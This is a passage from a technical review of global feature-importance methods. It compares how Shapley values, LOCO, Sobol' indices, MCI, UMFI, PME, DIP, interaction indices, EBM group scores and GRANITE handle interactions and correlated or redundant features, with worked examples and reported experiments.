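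All of these numbers are shares of the difference between two predictions. To get a global score, Belahcen and Mussard average the contributions over many pairs of inputs. In the loan data, loan amount and duration ranked highest under both splits. The averaged contributions sum to the mean change in the prediction, not to the variance or the error reduction, so positive and negative contributions can cancel.

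When the user does want to divide the variance, the objection to equal shares is weaker. In the same model, x1²·x2, let x1 and x2 be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The reference point is now the average prediction, so each feature has a main effect. The main effects of x1 and x2 account for 57 and 24 per cent of the variance, and the interaction for only 19 per cent. Splitting the interaction equally gives Shapley effects of exactly two-thirds for x1 and one-third for x2. Those exact fractions are a coincidence of this distribution, but the reason x1 gets the larger share is general. Its stronger influence already appears in its main effect, which is not split.

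## What changes when features are correlated

Most of the results so far assumed independent features. Under that assumption, main-effect scores in the variance form never sum to more than the total, and full-credit scores never sum to less. But real features overlap, as when the floor area of a house is a good guide to its number of rooms. Such redundancy can make interaction terms negative, and full credit then gives every participating feature the whole negative term.

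### Two copies of one predictor

In the earlier example of a model that outputs x1, where x2 is an exact copy of x1, the interaction term is −1. The three rules give these scores:

| Feature | Main-effect score | Shared credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The total is 1, so the earlier pattern is reversed. The main-effect scores now double count, because both features get credit for the same information. The full-credit scores are zero, because removing either column loses no information while the other remains. Full credit was the sensitive rule for interactions, but it is the least sensitive of the three for redundant features.

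Sharing credit helps only a little when a feature has many copies. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider an outcome that depends on a single feature with coefficient β, in data where all d features are identical and have variance 1. LOCO gives that feature 0 and the Shapley value gives it β²/d. With 20 identical features, each gets 5 per cent of the credit, although any one of them carries the whole signal. They call this correlation distortion, and reject the suggestion in earlier papers that Shapley values solve the problem.

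### Partial overlap

Partial correlation has a milder version of the same effect. Let the model be x1 + x2, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The output variance is 2 + 2ρ. If we know only x1, the best prediction of x2 is ρ·x1, so the best prediction of the output is (1 + ρ)·x1, which has variance (1 + ρ)². Removing x1 from the full set leaves x2, which also has value (1 + ρ)², so the loss is 1 − ρ². Dividing by the output variance gives

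first-order index = (1 + ρ)/2, total index = (1 − ρ)/2.

| Correlation ρ | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The "total" index is the smaller one whenever ρ is positive. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a technical note in the documentation of a software package for approximating slow simulators, gives these indices and warns that the name total sensitivity can mislead. (The note prints the model as x1 + 2·x2, but its indices are those of x1 + x2.)

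The interaction term of the pair is −2ρ(1 + ρ), which is positive when ρ is negative, even though the model only adds its inputs. At ρ = −0.5, a high x1 usually comes with a low x2 that cancels part of it, so x1 alone explains only a quarter of the variance, while the two together explain all of it. In the value function, this looks the same as an interaction. A positive term therefore no longer proves that the model combines two features non-additively. Interaction and redundancy can also cancel, so a term near zero no longer proves that the model combines them additively.

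### Interaction and redundancy together

Both effects occur in a small example. The features x1 and x2 are independent fair coin flips, x3 is a copy of x2, and the target is x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ and 0 when they match. If v measures information in bits, the sets {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x1, x2, x3} have value 1, and all other sets, including {x2, x3}, have value 0. The interaction terms are 1 for each of the two pairs that contain x1, and −1 for all three features together.

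| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main-effect score (added first) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full credit (removed from the full set) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Largest contribution to any set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Without x3, the copy of x2, x1 and x2 would each have a Shapley value of one half. When all three features are added in random order, x1 completes the XOR whenever x2 or x3 comes before it, which happens two-thirds of the time. But x2 completes it only in the order x1, x2, x3. Copying x2 therefore makes x1 look more important and x2 less, although neither has changed its relation to the target.

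The full-credit scores sum exactly to the total. If the features were independent, this would mean there are no interactions, but here the excess from the two pairs cancels the deficit from the negative three-way term.

The earlier advice to drop features from the lowest full-credit score upwards also fails, because here x2 and x3 both score 0, yet dropping both destroys the whole prediction. Recomputing the scores after each removal prevents this, since x3 scores 1 once x2 is gone. Scoring groups of features also helps. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, repeatedly adding the feature most correlated with the group, and plotting the loss from removing the whole group at each step. Starting with x2, the plot would jump from 0 to 1 when x3 is added.

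### Shapley effects outside the two indices

In the XOR example, x2 scores 0 whether it is added first or last, yet its Shapley value is 1/6. If the features were independent, the Shapley value would have to lie between those two scores, which are the first-order and total indices. Iooss and Prieur found that for a linear model with two correlated normal inputs, the Shapley effect still lies between the two indices, though the total index can be smaller than the first-order index. They call this the sandwich effect. With two inputs, it holds for any model, because the Shapley value is the average of the gains from adding the feature first and last.

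With three inputs, they give a counterexample that needs no exact copy. The model is

Y = X1 + X2·X3,

where all inputs are normal with mean 0, X1 and X3 have correlation ρ, and X2 is independent of both. Take variances of 1, which make the total 2, and let ρ² = 0.5, a correlation of about 0.71.

| Set that X3 joins | Value before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
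| X2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| X1, X2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The main-effect and full-credit scores of X3 are both 0.5, but its Shapley value is 0.58. Adding X3 yields the largest gain in the third row, where its partner X2 is present and its substitute X1 is absent. The two Sobol' indices exclude this gain because they measure only what X3 adds when no other features are present and when all the others are. For unit variances, the Shapley effect of X3 exceeds both indices when ρ² is between 3/7 and 3/5, which means |ρ| is between about 0.65 and 0.77.

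Monteiro and colleagues point out another limitation with correlated inputs: a Shapley effect mixes interaction and dependence, and the score alone doesn't show how much comes from each. (The DIP decomposition in the next section separates them.)

### Crediting the largest contribution

The last row of the XOR table uses a rule from *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*. The method, MCI for short, gives each feature its largest gain over all sets of other features:

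MCI score of i = maximum over S of v(S with i) − v(S).

MCI is meant for users like the geneticist mentioned earlier, who want to understand the data more than a model. Two genes that carry the same signal are equally interesting to such a user, even if a predictive model needs only one of them. The method rests on three axioms:

- Marginal contribution: a feature scores at least as much as the loss from removing it from the full set.
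- Elimination: deleting other features from the data can only lower a feature's score or leave it unchanged.
- Minimalism: the scores are the smallest that satisfy the first two axioms.

The Shapley value breaks the elimination axiom, because deleting a copy raises the score of the feature that remains.

The three axioms together make feature i's score equal to the largest gain from adding i to any set of features. If we delete every feature outside a set S except i, the first axiom requires i's score in the reduced data to be at least v(S with i) − v(S). By the second axiom, its score in the complete data cannot be lower. This holds for every S, so the score is at least the largest gain, and the third axiom, minimalism, sets it equal to that gain.

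For independent features and the variance form, a feature's gain is largest when it joins last, so MCI equals full credit. With correlated features, MCI keeps the sensitivity that full credit loses and restores the bound on removing a group. If an analyst removes the members one by one, the loss at each step is one of the removed feature's possible gains, so it cannot exceed that feature's MCI score. The group's MCI scores therefore sum to at least the actual loss, however strongly the features correlate.

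The drawback is that MCI scores are not additive. They sum to at least the total, and often to much more. In the XOR example, they sum to 3 when the total is 1. For two copies of one predictor, MCI gives each copy a score of 1, the same double counting as in the main-effect scores.

In return, MCI scores can stay the same when a feature is duplicated, as a second example shows. The outcome is f1 AND (f2 OR f3), with three independent fair binary features, and v measures information in bits. The Shapley values are 0.65 for f1 and 0.15 for each of the others. After three copies of f1 are added, each of its four columns scores 0.15, while f2 and f3 rise to 0.18 and rank highest. Shapley values could therefore make a suspected mechanism look unimportant because a laboratory measured several of its proteins. The MCI scores are 0.75 for f1 and 0.25 for each of the others, with or without the copies.

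Two experiments used breast cancer data from 571 patients, with 50 genes as features and four cancer subtypes as the outcome. In the first, the researchers checked how highly each method ranked genes known to relate to breast cancer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. For the top three places, MCI scored 1.00, Shapley values 0.77 and full credit 0.30. In the second, they added three copies of the top-ranked gene. MCI's top three did not change, but under Shapley values the top gene fell and the third-ranked gene moved to first.

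However, scoring each gene on its own also achieved 1.00 in the first experiment and perfect stability in the second. The researchers suspect that these genes have no significant synergies. The results therefore support giving redundant genes full scores, but provide little evidence about how MCI handles interactions in real data.

MCI also takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation covers all 2^d sets of features, so the researchers instead searched 32,768 random orders of the 50 genes. With exact values of v, such a search can miss the true maximum but can't exceed it, so it gives a lower bound. But when the values of v are noisy estimates, taking the maximum tends to select the largest upward errors, which inflates scores, even for irrelevant features.

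### Objections to the maximum

*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) shows that MCI can credit a feature that is unrelated to the outcome, even without noise. In its example, smoking causes cancer and also makes people chew gum. Doctors recommend gum for earaches, which are unrelated to cancer. If the data includes gum and earaches but not smoking, knowing whether someone has an earache improves the prediction, because a gum chewer without an earache is more likely to smoke than one with an earache.

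In a linear version, smoking and earache are independent with variance 1, gum is their sum, and the outcome equals smoking. Earache alone explains none of the variance in the outcome, gum alone explains half, and together they explain all of it, since gum minus earache is smoking. Earache's MCI score and full-credit score are both 0.5, so the objection isn't specific to the maximum. The score is right as a statement about prediction, but a researcher would be wrong to read it as evidence that earaches relate to cancer.

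Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, repeat this objection and add two more, about MCI's exponential running time and its treatment of interacting features that are also correlated. In the model X1 + X2·X3, the partner of X3 and its substitute were different features, so a set could include the partner without the substitute. If one feature plays both roles, any set that includes the partner also includes the substitute, so MCI underrates the interaction.

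Their alternative, UMFI, changes the other features before measuring the gain. To score feature i, the analyst

1. transforms the other features so that they no longer carry any information about i, while losing as little other information as possible;
2. measures how well a model predicts the outcome from the transformed features;
3. measures how well a model predicts it from the transformed features plus i, and takes the difference.

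The simplest transformation linearly regresses each other feature on i and keeps only the residual. In the XOR example, removing the information about x2 from x3 leaves nothing, while x1 is unchanged. Adding x2 back raises the explained information from 0 to 1, so x2 scores 1. The other two features also score 1 by the same argument. In the gum example, removing earache from gum leaves smoking, which already predicts the outcome perfectly, so earache scores 0.

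Janssen and colleagues want a score for scientific use to satisfy three axioms. The first is MCI's elimination axiom. The second requires that adding redundant features change no existing score and that copies of a feature score equally. The third requires that a feature score above zero exactly when it is "blood related" to the outcome, meaning that one causes the other, directly or indirectly, or that they share a cause. They prove that UMFI satisfies all three for jointly normal data, provided that v measures information about the outcome and that the statistical associations reflect the causal structure.

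In simulations with 1,000 observations and four features, x1 and x2 were correlated and interacted, while x3 and x4 were correlated but did not interact. MCI scored all four about equally, while UMFI scored x1 and x2 clearly higher than x3 and x4. In another simulation, built like the gum example, MCI assigned more than half of the total importance to two features unrelated to the outcome, and UMFI assigned them almost none.

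They also returned to the breast cancer data, where they left ten genes known to matter unchanged and shuffled the values of the other 40. Over 200 runs, MCI's median score was above zero for every shuffled gene. UMFI's median was above zero for only one of them with linear regression, and for nine with a more flexible transformation. This test is hard on MCI because it counts any positive score, however small, as an error, and because the MCI version used here assumed that the best set contains at most two genes. Both methods gave the ten unshuffled genes substantial scores, in a similar order.

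UMFI needs only two models per feature. It processed about 4,000 features in an hour with linear regression, while exact MCI processed 19. But UMFI's scores varied much more between runs, and neither transformation made the features independent in a hydrology dataset where they overlapped more heavily.

Dropping features with a UMFI score of 0 can make predictions much worse, a drawback that the comparison on shuffled genes cannot reveal. In the gum example, earache scores 0, but deleting its column halves the variance that the remaining data can explain. The score suits a search for related variables, but it should not guide the removal of columns.

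### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but the two features are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ. Because x2 helps predict x1, x2 alone explains a share ρ² of the output's variance. It adds nothing once x1 is known. The Shapley value averages these two contributions, so x2 scores ρ²/2 and x1 scores 1 − ρ²/2. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated this case with a correlation of 0.6, for which the formula gives x2 18 per cent of the variance. Their estimates for x2 were above zero.

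Crediting x2 violates no axiom, because x2 adds ρ² to the empty set and so is not a null player. Whether the credit is a mistake depends on the question being asked. Iooss and Prieur treat it as a useful reminder that an input the model doesn't use can still matter through its correlation with one it does use. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that it can lead to false discoveries, because x2 has no information about the outcome beyond what x1 provides.

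Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, refer to the phenomenon by its existing name, Shapley's joke, and propose scores that avoid it while still summing to the total. Like the Shapley value, their proportional marginal effects (PME) average over orders in which an analyst removes features and charges each one with the loss it causes. The orders are no longer equally likely. The probability of an order is proportional to

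1 / (product of the losses after each removal),

so orders that start with cheap removals count for more. If removing x2 first costs nothing, orders that start with x2 receive all the probability, and x2 scores exactly 0.

With two features, PME rescales the full-credit scores to sum to the total. In the example, full credit is 1 − ρ² for x1 and 0 for x2, so PME gives x1 the whole variance. Weighting orders by the gains from adding features would not give this result, because x2 has a positive value when it is added first. Herin and colleagues prove that if no feature is an exact function of the others, features the model doesn't need score 0 and all others score above 0.

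If one feature is an exact copy of another, removing either one first doesn't harm the prediction, so PME gives each one half, even if the model uses only x1. A near-copy with a correlation of 0.999 would score 0. In the XOR example, PME removes either x2 or x3 first. It is then equally likely to remove x1 or the remaining copy, and removing either destroys the prediction. PME therefore gives x1 one half and each copy a quarter, so the copy no longer inflates the score of x1.

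PME also divides credit differently among features that the model does use. Suppose the model is X1 + 3·X2 + X3, where each feature has a variance of 1, X2 and X3 have a correlation of 0.9, and X1 is independent of both. The Shapley effects of X2 and X3 are 52 and 42 per cent, whereas PME gives them 85 and 9. The PME split reflects the formula better because it matches the ratio of the squared coefficients, 9 to 1. This is an advantage for a simulator with known equations, but less clearly so for a trained model, because small changes in the training data can shift weight between strongly correlated features and so change their PME scores.

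PME changes how features split an interaction even when they are independent. In the house-price model, it gives location 2,917 and size 5,833, so location receives two-thirds of the interaction term of 625 although it has the smaller main effect. PME therefore cannot provide both equal shares for interactions and zeros for unused features. Herin and colleagues recommend reading it alongside the Shapley effects, because a feature with a PME of zero and a positive Shapley effect matters only through its correlation with others.

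### Two ways of removing a feature

All the calculations above use conditional removal, which averages the prediction over the missing features given the values of the present ones. If x2 is missing and x1 is known, the average still uses the information x1 carries about x2. Marginal removal instead fills in x2 from its overall distribution, which breaks the correlation between x1 and x2.

The difference determines whether an unused feature gets credit. Harel and colleagues discuss two regressions trained on two identical features with variance 1. A lasso regression, which favours few nonzero coefficients, puts all the weight on one feature, say x1. A ridge regression, which favours small coefficients, splits the weight and outputs (x1 + x2)/2. On real data, the two models make the same predictions.

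| | Conditional, either model | Marginal, lasso | Marginal, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of x1 alone | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Value of x2 alone | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Value of both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of x1, x2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Conditional removal cannot distinguish the two models, because it depends only on how the predictions relate to the data. Marginal removal shows which columns each model uses. An auditor may need both methods. If a lending model ignores gender but uses an occupation code correlated with it, marginal removal gives gender a score of 0, while conditional removal gives it a positive score because the decisions are still correlated with gender.

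Redundancy makes interaction terms negative only under conditional removal. In the ridge column, the interaction term is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, although the model has no interaction and the features are copies. For the model x1 + x2 with correlation ρ, the term is 2ρ under marginal removal and −2ρ(1 + ρ) under conditional removal, so the two have opposite signs.

Permutation importance removes a feature marginally, while LOCO removes it conditionally, because the retrained model can use the information the other features carry about it. In the model x1 + x2 with ρ = 0.9, the permutation importance of x1 is 2 and its LOCO score is 0.19. Halving the permutation score recovers the LOCO score when features are independent and the model is correct, but here it gives 1. The SAGE procedure described earlier fills in missing features from randomly sampled rows, so it is also marginal. Reyero Lobo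 and colleagues distinguish it from a conditional version and find that the two can rank features differently.

Marginal removal produces combinations that never occur, such as a house with ten rooms and 20 square metres of floor, so the scores depend on the model's predictions in regions without training data. Verdinelli and Wasserman tested this with an outcome of 5·w plus noise and a second feature that was roughly 3·w². They estimated the LOCO score that w would have if it were independent of the other features. This score should not depend on the correlation, but the estimate was much too low. Conditional removal avoids impossible combinations, but the analyst has to estimate how the missing features depend on the present ones, or retrain the model for each set of features.

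As a compromise, Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing a feature's LOCO score by the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. In the model x1 + x2, both quantities equal 1 − ρ², so the result is 1, the squared coefficient, unless the correlation is perfect. In nonlinear models, the division reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. When the features are exact copies, the ratio is 0/0, and Verdinelli and Wasserman consider it reasonable to say that the importance of a perfectly correlated feature cannot be estimated.

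## Reporting interactions separately instead of assigning them to features

Full and shared credit both assign every interaction term to individual features, giving one number per feature. An analyst who can report more numbers could instead split each feature's score into labelled parts, give groups of features their own scores, or divide the data into regions where interactions are so weak that the crediting rules nearly agree. All of these make the report longer, and the analyst often still has to choose between full and shared credit at another point.

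### Standalone, interaction and dependence parts

With the best possible predictions, a feature's LOCO score is its value alone plus a correction:

LOCO score of i = v({i}) + [total − v({i}) − v(all other features)].

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, call the bracket the cooperative impact. For two features, it is their interaction term, and interaction and redundancy can cancel within it. In their example, the outcome is x1 + x2 + √6·x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Each feature alone explains half the variance, and both together explain all of it. The outcome x1 + x2 with independent features gives the same shares, so no score computed from these shares can distinguish the two cases.

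Their method, DIP (short for disentangling interactions and dependencies), gets the missing information from an extra model. This model, g, can combine the other features in any way, but it can only add the effect of feature i to theirs:

g(x) = g_i(x_i) + g_rest(all other features).

The part of the best prediction f that g cannot reproduce, h = f − g, is the pure interaction between feature i and the rest. Because g is the best fit of its kind, h is uncorrelated with every function of x_i alone and every function of the other features alone. The variances therefore separate, and

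cooperative impact = Var(h) − cross-predictability − 2·Cov(g_i, g_rest).

Cross-predictability is the variance of g_i that the other features can predict, plus the variance of g_rest that feature i can predict. A LOCO score has a standalone part v({i}), an interaction part Var(h), and a dependence part, which subtracts cross-predictability and the covariance term. In the example with √6, the interaction part is 0.26 of the variance. Subtracting 0.07 for cross-predictability and 0.19 for the covariance term leaves a cooperative impact of zero.

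The dependence part can also be positive. Suppose students get 4 exam points for doing their homework and 2 for attending a review session, and those who do the homework tend to skip the session. In König and colleagues' version of this example, attendance alone explains none of the variance, because students who attend gain 2 points but are less likely to have done the homework. Homework alone explains 2.25 of the total 3. The LOCO score of attendance is therefore 0.75, all from the dependence part, in which cross-predictability subtracts 1.25 and the negative covariance adds 2.

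A table of correlations cannot replace this calculation, because two features can be strongly correlated even when the dependence part is zero. This happens, for example, if the features are two-digit numbers that share their first digit but have independent last digits, and the outcome is the sum of those last digits.

For independent features, the dependence part is always zero, the standalone part is the main-effect score, and the interaction part is full credit minus the main-effect score. In the running example, x1·x2 + x3, x1 and x2 each have an interaction part of 1, although the model contains only one product. DIP labels the double counting but does not remove it. König and colleagues also apply the split to Shapley values by averaging it over all the gains in the Shapley formula, which gives x1 and x2 interaction parts of 0.5 each.

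### Estimating DIP, and what it found

Besides the full model, each feature needs three more fits: a model with only that feature, a model without it (which LOCO needs anyway), and g. The analyst measures the explained variance of each on test data and calculates

interaction part = explained variance of f − explained variance of g,

dependence part = cooperative impact − interaction part.

The paper's theorem and its estimation procedure give the dependence term opposite signs. This report uses the sign for which the term is added to the other two parts. On a laptop, splitting the LOCO scores took about ten minutes per dataset. Splitting Shapley values, estimated from 100 random orders, took about an hour and a half.

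One dataset had quality ratings and ten chemical measurements for 6,496 wines. LOCO ranked density and residual sugar highest and scored citric acidity near zero. DIP showed that citric acidity is one of the best predictors on its own, but other features, including volatile acidity, carry much of the same information. Residual sugar has little predictive value alone, and its score comes from the dependence part. Sugar raises density (correlation 0.55), and denser wines tend to have lower ratings. The correlation between sugar and quality is −0.03 across all wines but averages 0.17 among wines of similar density.

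In data on California house prices, longitude and latitude had the highest LOCO scores, mostly from interactions, since the two together determine the location. Income and proximity to the ocean had low LOCO scores despite being useful on their own.

The interaction part depends on which other features are in the data. When König and colleagues paired residual sugar with one other wine feature at a time, interactions played a larger role than when all features were present. They explain that a model with only two features has to use interactions to capture what other features could otherwise explain. A large interaction part therefore does not prove that two substances act jointly on wine quality.

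### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Redundancy can also hide an interaction from DIP completely. In the earlier XOR example, where x3 is a copy of x2, the LOCO score of x2 is zero. Its standalone part is zero because x2 alone predicts nothing, and its interaction part is zero because g can already combine x1 with x3. The dependence part is the remainder, so it is also zero.

Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, avoid this problem by comparing a feature's gains over different sets of other features:

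- unique part = smallest gain,
- redundant part = gain when added first − smallest gain,
- synergistic part = largest gain − gain when added first.

The parts sum to the largest gain, which is the MCI score from the previous section. For x2 in the XOR example, the largest gain comes from adding it to x1 alone, and the whole score is synergistic. The following table compares the two splits, with every number a share of the outcome's variance:

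| Feature and outcome | Standalone | Interaction | Dependence | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 in x1·x2, independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 in x1 + x2, correlation 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x1 in x1 + x2, correlation −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x2 in x1 XOR x2, with a copy of x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The synergistic part can come from a product in the model, as in the first row, or from a negative correlation in a model that only adds, as in the third. DIP separates these cases, but its dependence part combines losses from redundancy with gains from correlations like the one in the third row. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues consider the two methods complementary and point out that their search identifies a feature's partners, while DIP does so only if the analyst runs it pair by pair.

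Finding the smallest and largest gains means searching 2^(d−1) sets per feature, so they use a greedy shortcut. It repeatedly adds the other feature that changes the gain most, and stops when the change is no larger than a shuffled feature would produce by chance. An exhaustive search gave the same results on their datasets, but the shortcut can miss an interaction of three or more features. For the product z2·z3·z4, adding only z3 or only z4 leaves the gain of z2 at zero, so the search stops before adding both.

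They tested the method on simulated detector signals from 4.75 million protons and pions, where the task was to tell the two particles apart. Momentum had a small unique part but a clear synergy with velocity, which makes physical sense because the two together determine a particle's mass. On the wine data, they again found a synergy between density and residual sugar. Their model there was a linear regression, which cannot represent products of features, so the synergy must come from the correlation between the two.

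### Giving pairs their own scores

Splitting scores into parts still leaves one row per feature, so DIP cannot distinguish the earlier models x1·x2 + x3·x4 and x1·x3 + x2·x4. Distinguishing them requires a score for each pair of features.

Interaction indices provide such scores. For a pair i and j and a set T of other features, they start from the joint gain

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T),

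and average it over sets T. If no interaction involves more than two features, this joint gain is m({i, j}) for every T, so the weights in the average do not matter. A larger interaction contributes to the joint gain only when T contains all its other members. Its weight in the pair's score is therefore the probability that those members are already present, just as for single features.

Suppose the only interaction among three features is a three-way term worth 1, and the report lists only single features and pairs. Full credit adds each pair last, when the third feature is always present, so every pair scores 1. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one unit and adds it and the third feature in random order. The third feature comes first half the time, so each pair scores 1/2. The Shapley–Taylor index puts all three features in random order and credits a pair only when the third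 feature comes before both of its members. This happens one time in three, so each pair scores 1/3.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The total is 1, so a list of pairs can double count a three-way term just as a list of features double counts a pair. The n-Shapley values restore the sum by keeping the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index and lowering the single-feature scores. This gives each feature a negative individual score, even though no feature has any effect alone. The Shapley–Taylor index avoids this because each of its single-feature scores is just that feature's main effect.

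*SHAP-IQ* describes the choice of index as an open question. The axioms that determine a unique Shapley value for single features don't determine a unique answer for groups, and researchers have proposed three extensions based on different additional axioms. Including three-way scores would resolve the example above, because the term would have its own row. But with 20 features, adding all groups of three to a list of single features and pairs increases it from 210 entries to 1,350.

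The scores also take a lot of computation because the average runs over exponentially many sets. SHAP-IQ samples sets T and uses every evaluation of v(T) to update the scores of all pairs and larger groups at once. Older sampling methods for the Shapley interaction and Shapley–Taylor indices need many evaluations for each round of updates. SHAP-IQ also preserves the exact sum of the Shapley–Taylor and n-Shapley scores, even when the individual estimates are rough.

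### Models that list their pair terms

An analyst can also get pair scores by training a model that consists of separate terms. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up a constant, one curve per feature and one surface per included pair. During training, a step called purification moves everything that a single feature can explain out of the pair surfaces and into the curves. This produces a functional ANOVA decomposition with no terms beyond pairs, so the analyst can read the interactions from the model without extra sampling. But the analyst has to use this kind of model, which leaves out three-way interactions.

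The usual importance score of an EBM term is the average absolute value of its contribution. For the house-price model, the scores in thousands are 50 for location, 75 for size and 25 for their interaction. Each score can easily be read as a typical change in price, but the scores are not shares of a total. They sum to 150, while the predictions differ from their mean by only 75 on average, because the terms partly cancel for some houses.

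Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, extend the score to a group of features by adding their curves before taking the absolute value:

importance of G = average of |sum of f_i(x_i) over all i in G|.

The analyst can define groups after training, let them overlap, and score them without retraining. A group's score never exceeds the sum of its members' scores, and adding pure noise features barely changes it. When two features are identical, an EBM splits their signal evenly between the two curves, and a group containing both recovers the whole signal.

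However, using absolute values can hide a feature's contribution. In the house-price model, location and size together contribute plus or minus 125 for half the houses and plus or minus 25 for the other half, so their average absolute contribution is 75. Size alone has the same score, so adding location to the group appears to contribute nothing. If the score were variance, adding location would raise the group's value from 5,625 to 8,125.

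Bosschieter and colleagues report a stronger case in a simulation with two highly correlated features, x and z, where the outcome is 1 if x is greater than z. The curves for x and z have opposite slopes and nearly cancel, so the two features score lower as a group than either does alone. The paper suggests dividing scores by the importance of all features together. In this simulation that is the group's score, so x and z would each score more than 100 per cent.

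The formula also leaves out the pair surfaces. In the running example, it gives the group of x1 and x2 a score of zero, because their curves are flat and the pair surface contains their product. An analyst can fix this by adding the surface whenever the group contains both features. If it contains only one, the analyst again has to decide whether to count the interaction in full, in part or not at all.

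### Dividing the data until the rules agree

Some interactions disappear within part of the data. In the running example, the model is x1 + x3 where x2 = 1 and −x1 + x3 where x2 = −1. Within each region, x1 and x3 score 1 under every rule, and x2 scores 0 because it no longer varies. Reporting the two regions separately therefore avoids the choice between full and shared credit.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) searches for such regions with a decision tree. For each possible split, the algorithm computes two kinds of scores within the resulting regions, such as main-effect and full-credit scores, and measures the gap between them for each feature. For these two kinds, the gap is the sum of the feature's interaction terms with other features. The algorithm adds up the absolute or squared gaps over all features and regions, picks the split with the smallest total, and repeats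 the search inside each region. It stops at a maximum depth or when a region would have too few rows, and then undoes splits that achieved little.

GADGET, an earlier method by Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, splits the data to find regions where each feature's local effects vary little, because changing a feature that doesn't interact with others has the same effect in every row. Herbinger and colleagues treat GADGET as a special case of their framework. They also prove that, when features are independent, the average squared gap between a feature's full and main effects in single predictions, summed over all features, equals the sum of the gaps between the variance-based scores. A tree that minimises the local gap therefore also minimises the global one.

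They tested GRANITE on models that predict hourly bike rentals from ten features. They found the regions with training data and measured the gap between full-credit and main-effect scores, in the loss form, on test data. The table gives the remaining gap as a percentage of the gap without any split:

| Model | 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 42 | 16 | 6 |
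| Neural network | 36 | 12 | 3 |
| Random forest | 41 | 15 | 4 |

Whether a day was a working day mattered only through interactions, and the tree split on it. In the variance-based scores, temperature mattered more than the year on non-working days after the early morning, while the year mattered more on working days. A single global ranking would have hidden this reversal. The same algorithm can also look for regions where conditional and marginal removal agree. With up to eight regions, the gap between conditional and marginal permutation importance fell to 2–5 per cent of its original size.

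Regional scores leave out the effect of the feature that defines the regions. If we split the house-price model by size, location has a variance of 5,625 among big houses and 625 among small ones, a difference that a global score would hide. The two values average 3,125, which is the full-credit score of location. The remaining 5,625 of the total comes from the difference between the average prices of big and small houses, and no regional score includes it. Location therefore gets the whole interaction. Splitting by location would give it to size instead, as in the rule that adds features in a fixed order. Readers therefore have to treat the tree as part of the explanation, or they will conclude that the splitting feature doesn't matter.

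The number of regions can also grow quickly. For k separate products of two binary features each, removing all interactions takes 2^k regions, or 32 for five products. Splitting never removes smooth interactions completely. If x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, a split at x2 = 0 leaves a quarter of the variance of the model x1·x2 in the interaction, and four equal regions leave a sixteenth. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth effects may need many regions. As a compromise, GRANITE can ignore pair interactions and split only to remove larger ones. On the bike data, this took only one split, by working day, and left a joint effect of hour and temperature to plot in each region.

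The most demanding step for the analyst is computing a table of predictions for inputs that combine each feature's value from one row with the other features' values from another. With 1,000 rows and ten features, this takes about ten million predictions. Memory use grows with the square of the number of rows, so the researchers used a sample of 1,000.

### Standalone and in-context effects in single cases

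A tree shows where a feature's effect changes, but an applicant or patient may want to know how a feature acted in their own case. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares two effects. The standalone effect is the average change in the prediction when one feature of a randomly drawn background row takes the person's value. The in-context effect is the average change when that feature goes from a background value to the person's own value and their other features stay fixed. The difference between the two is the interaction effect. The standalone and in-context effects are the local counterparts of main-effect and full-credit scores, respectively.

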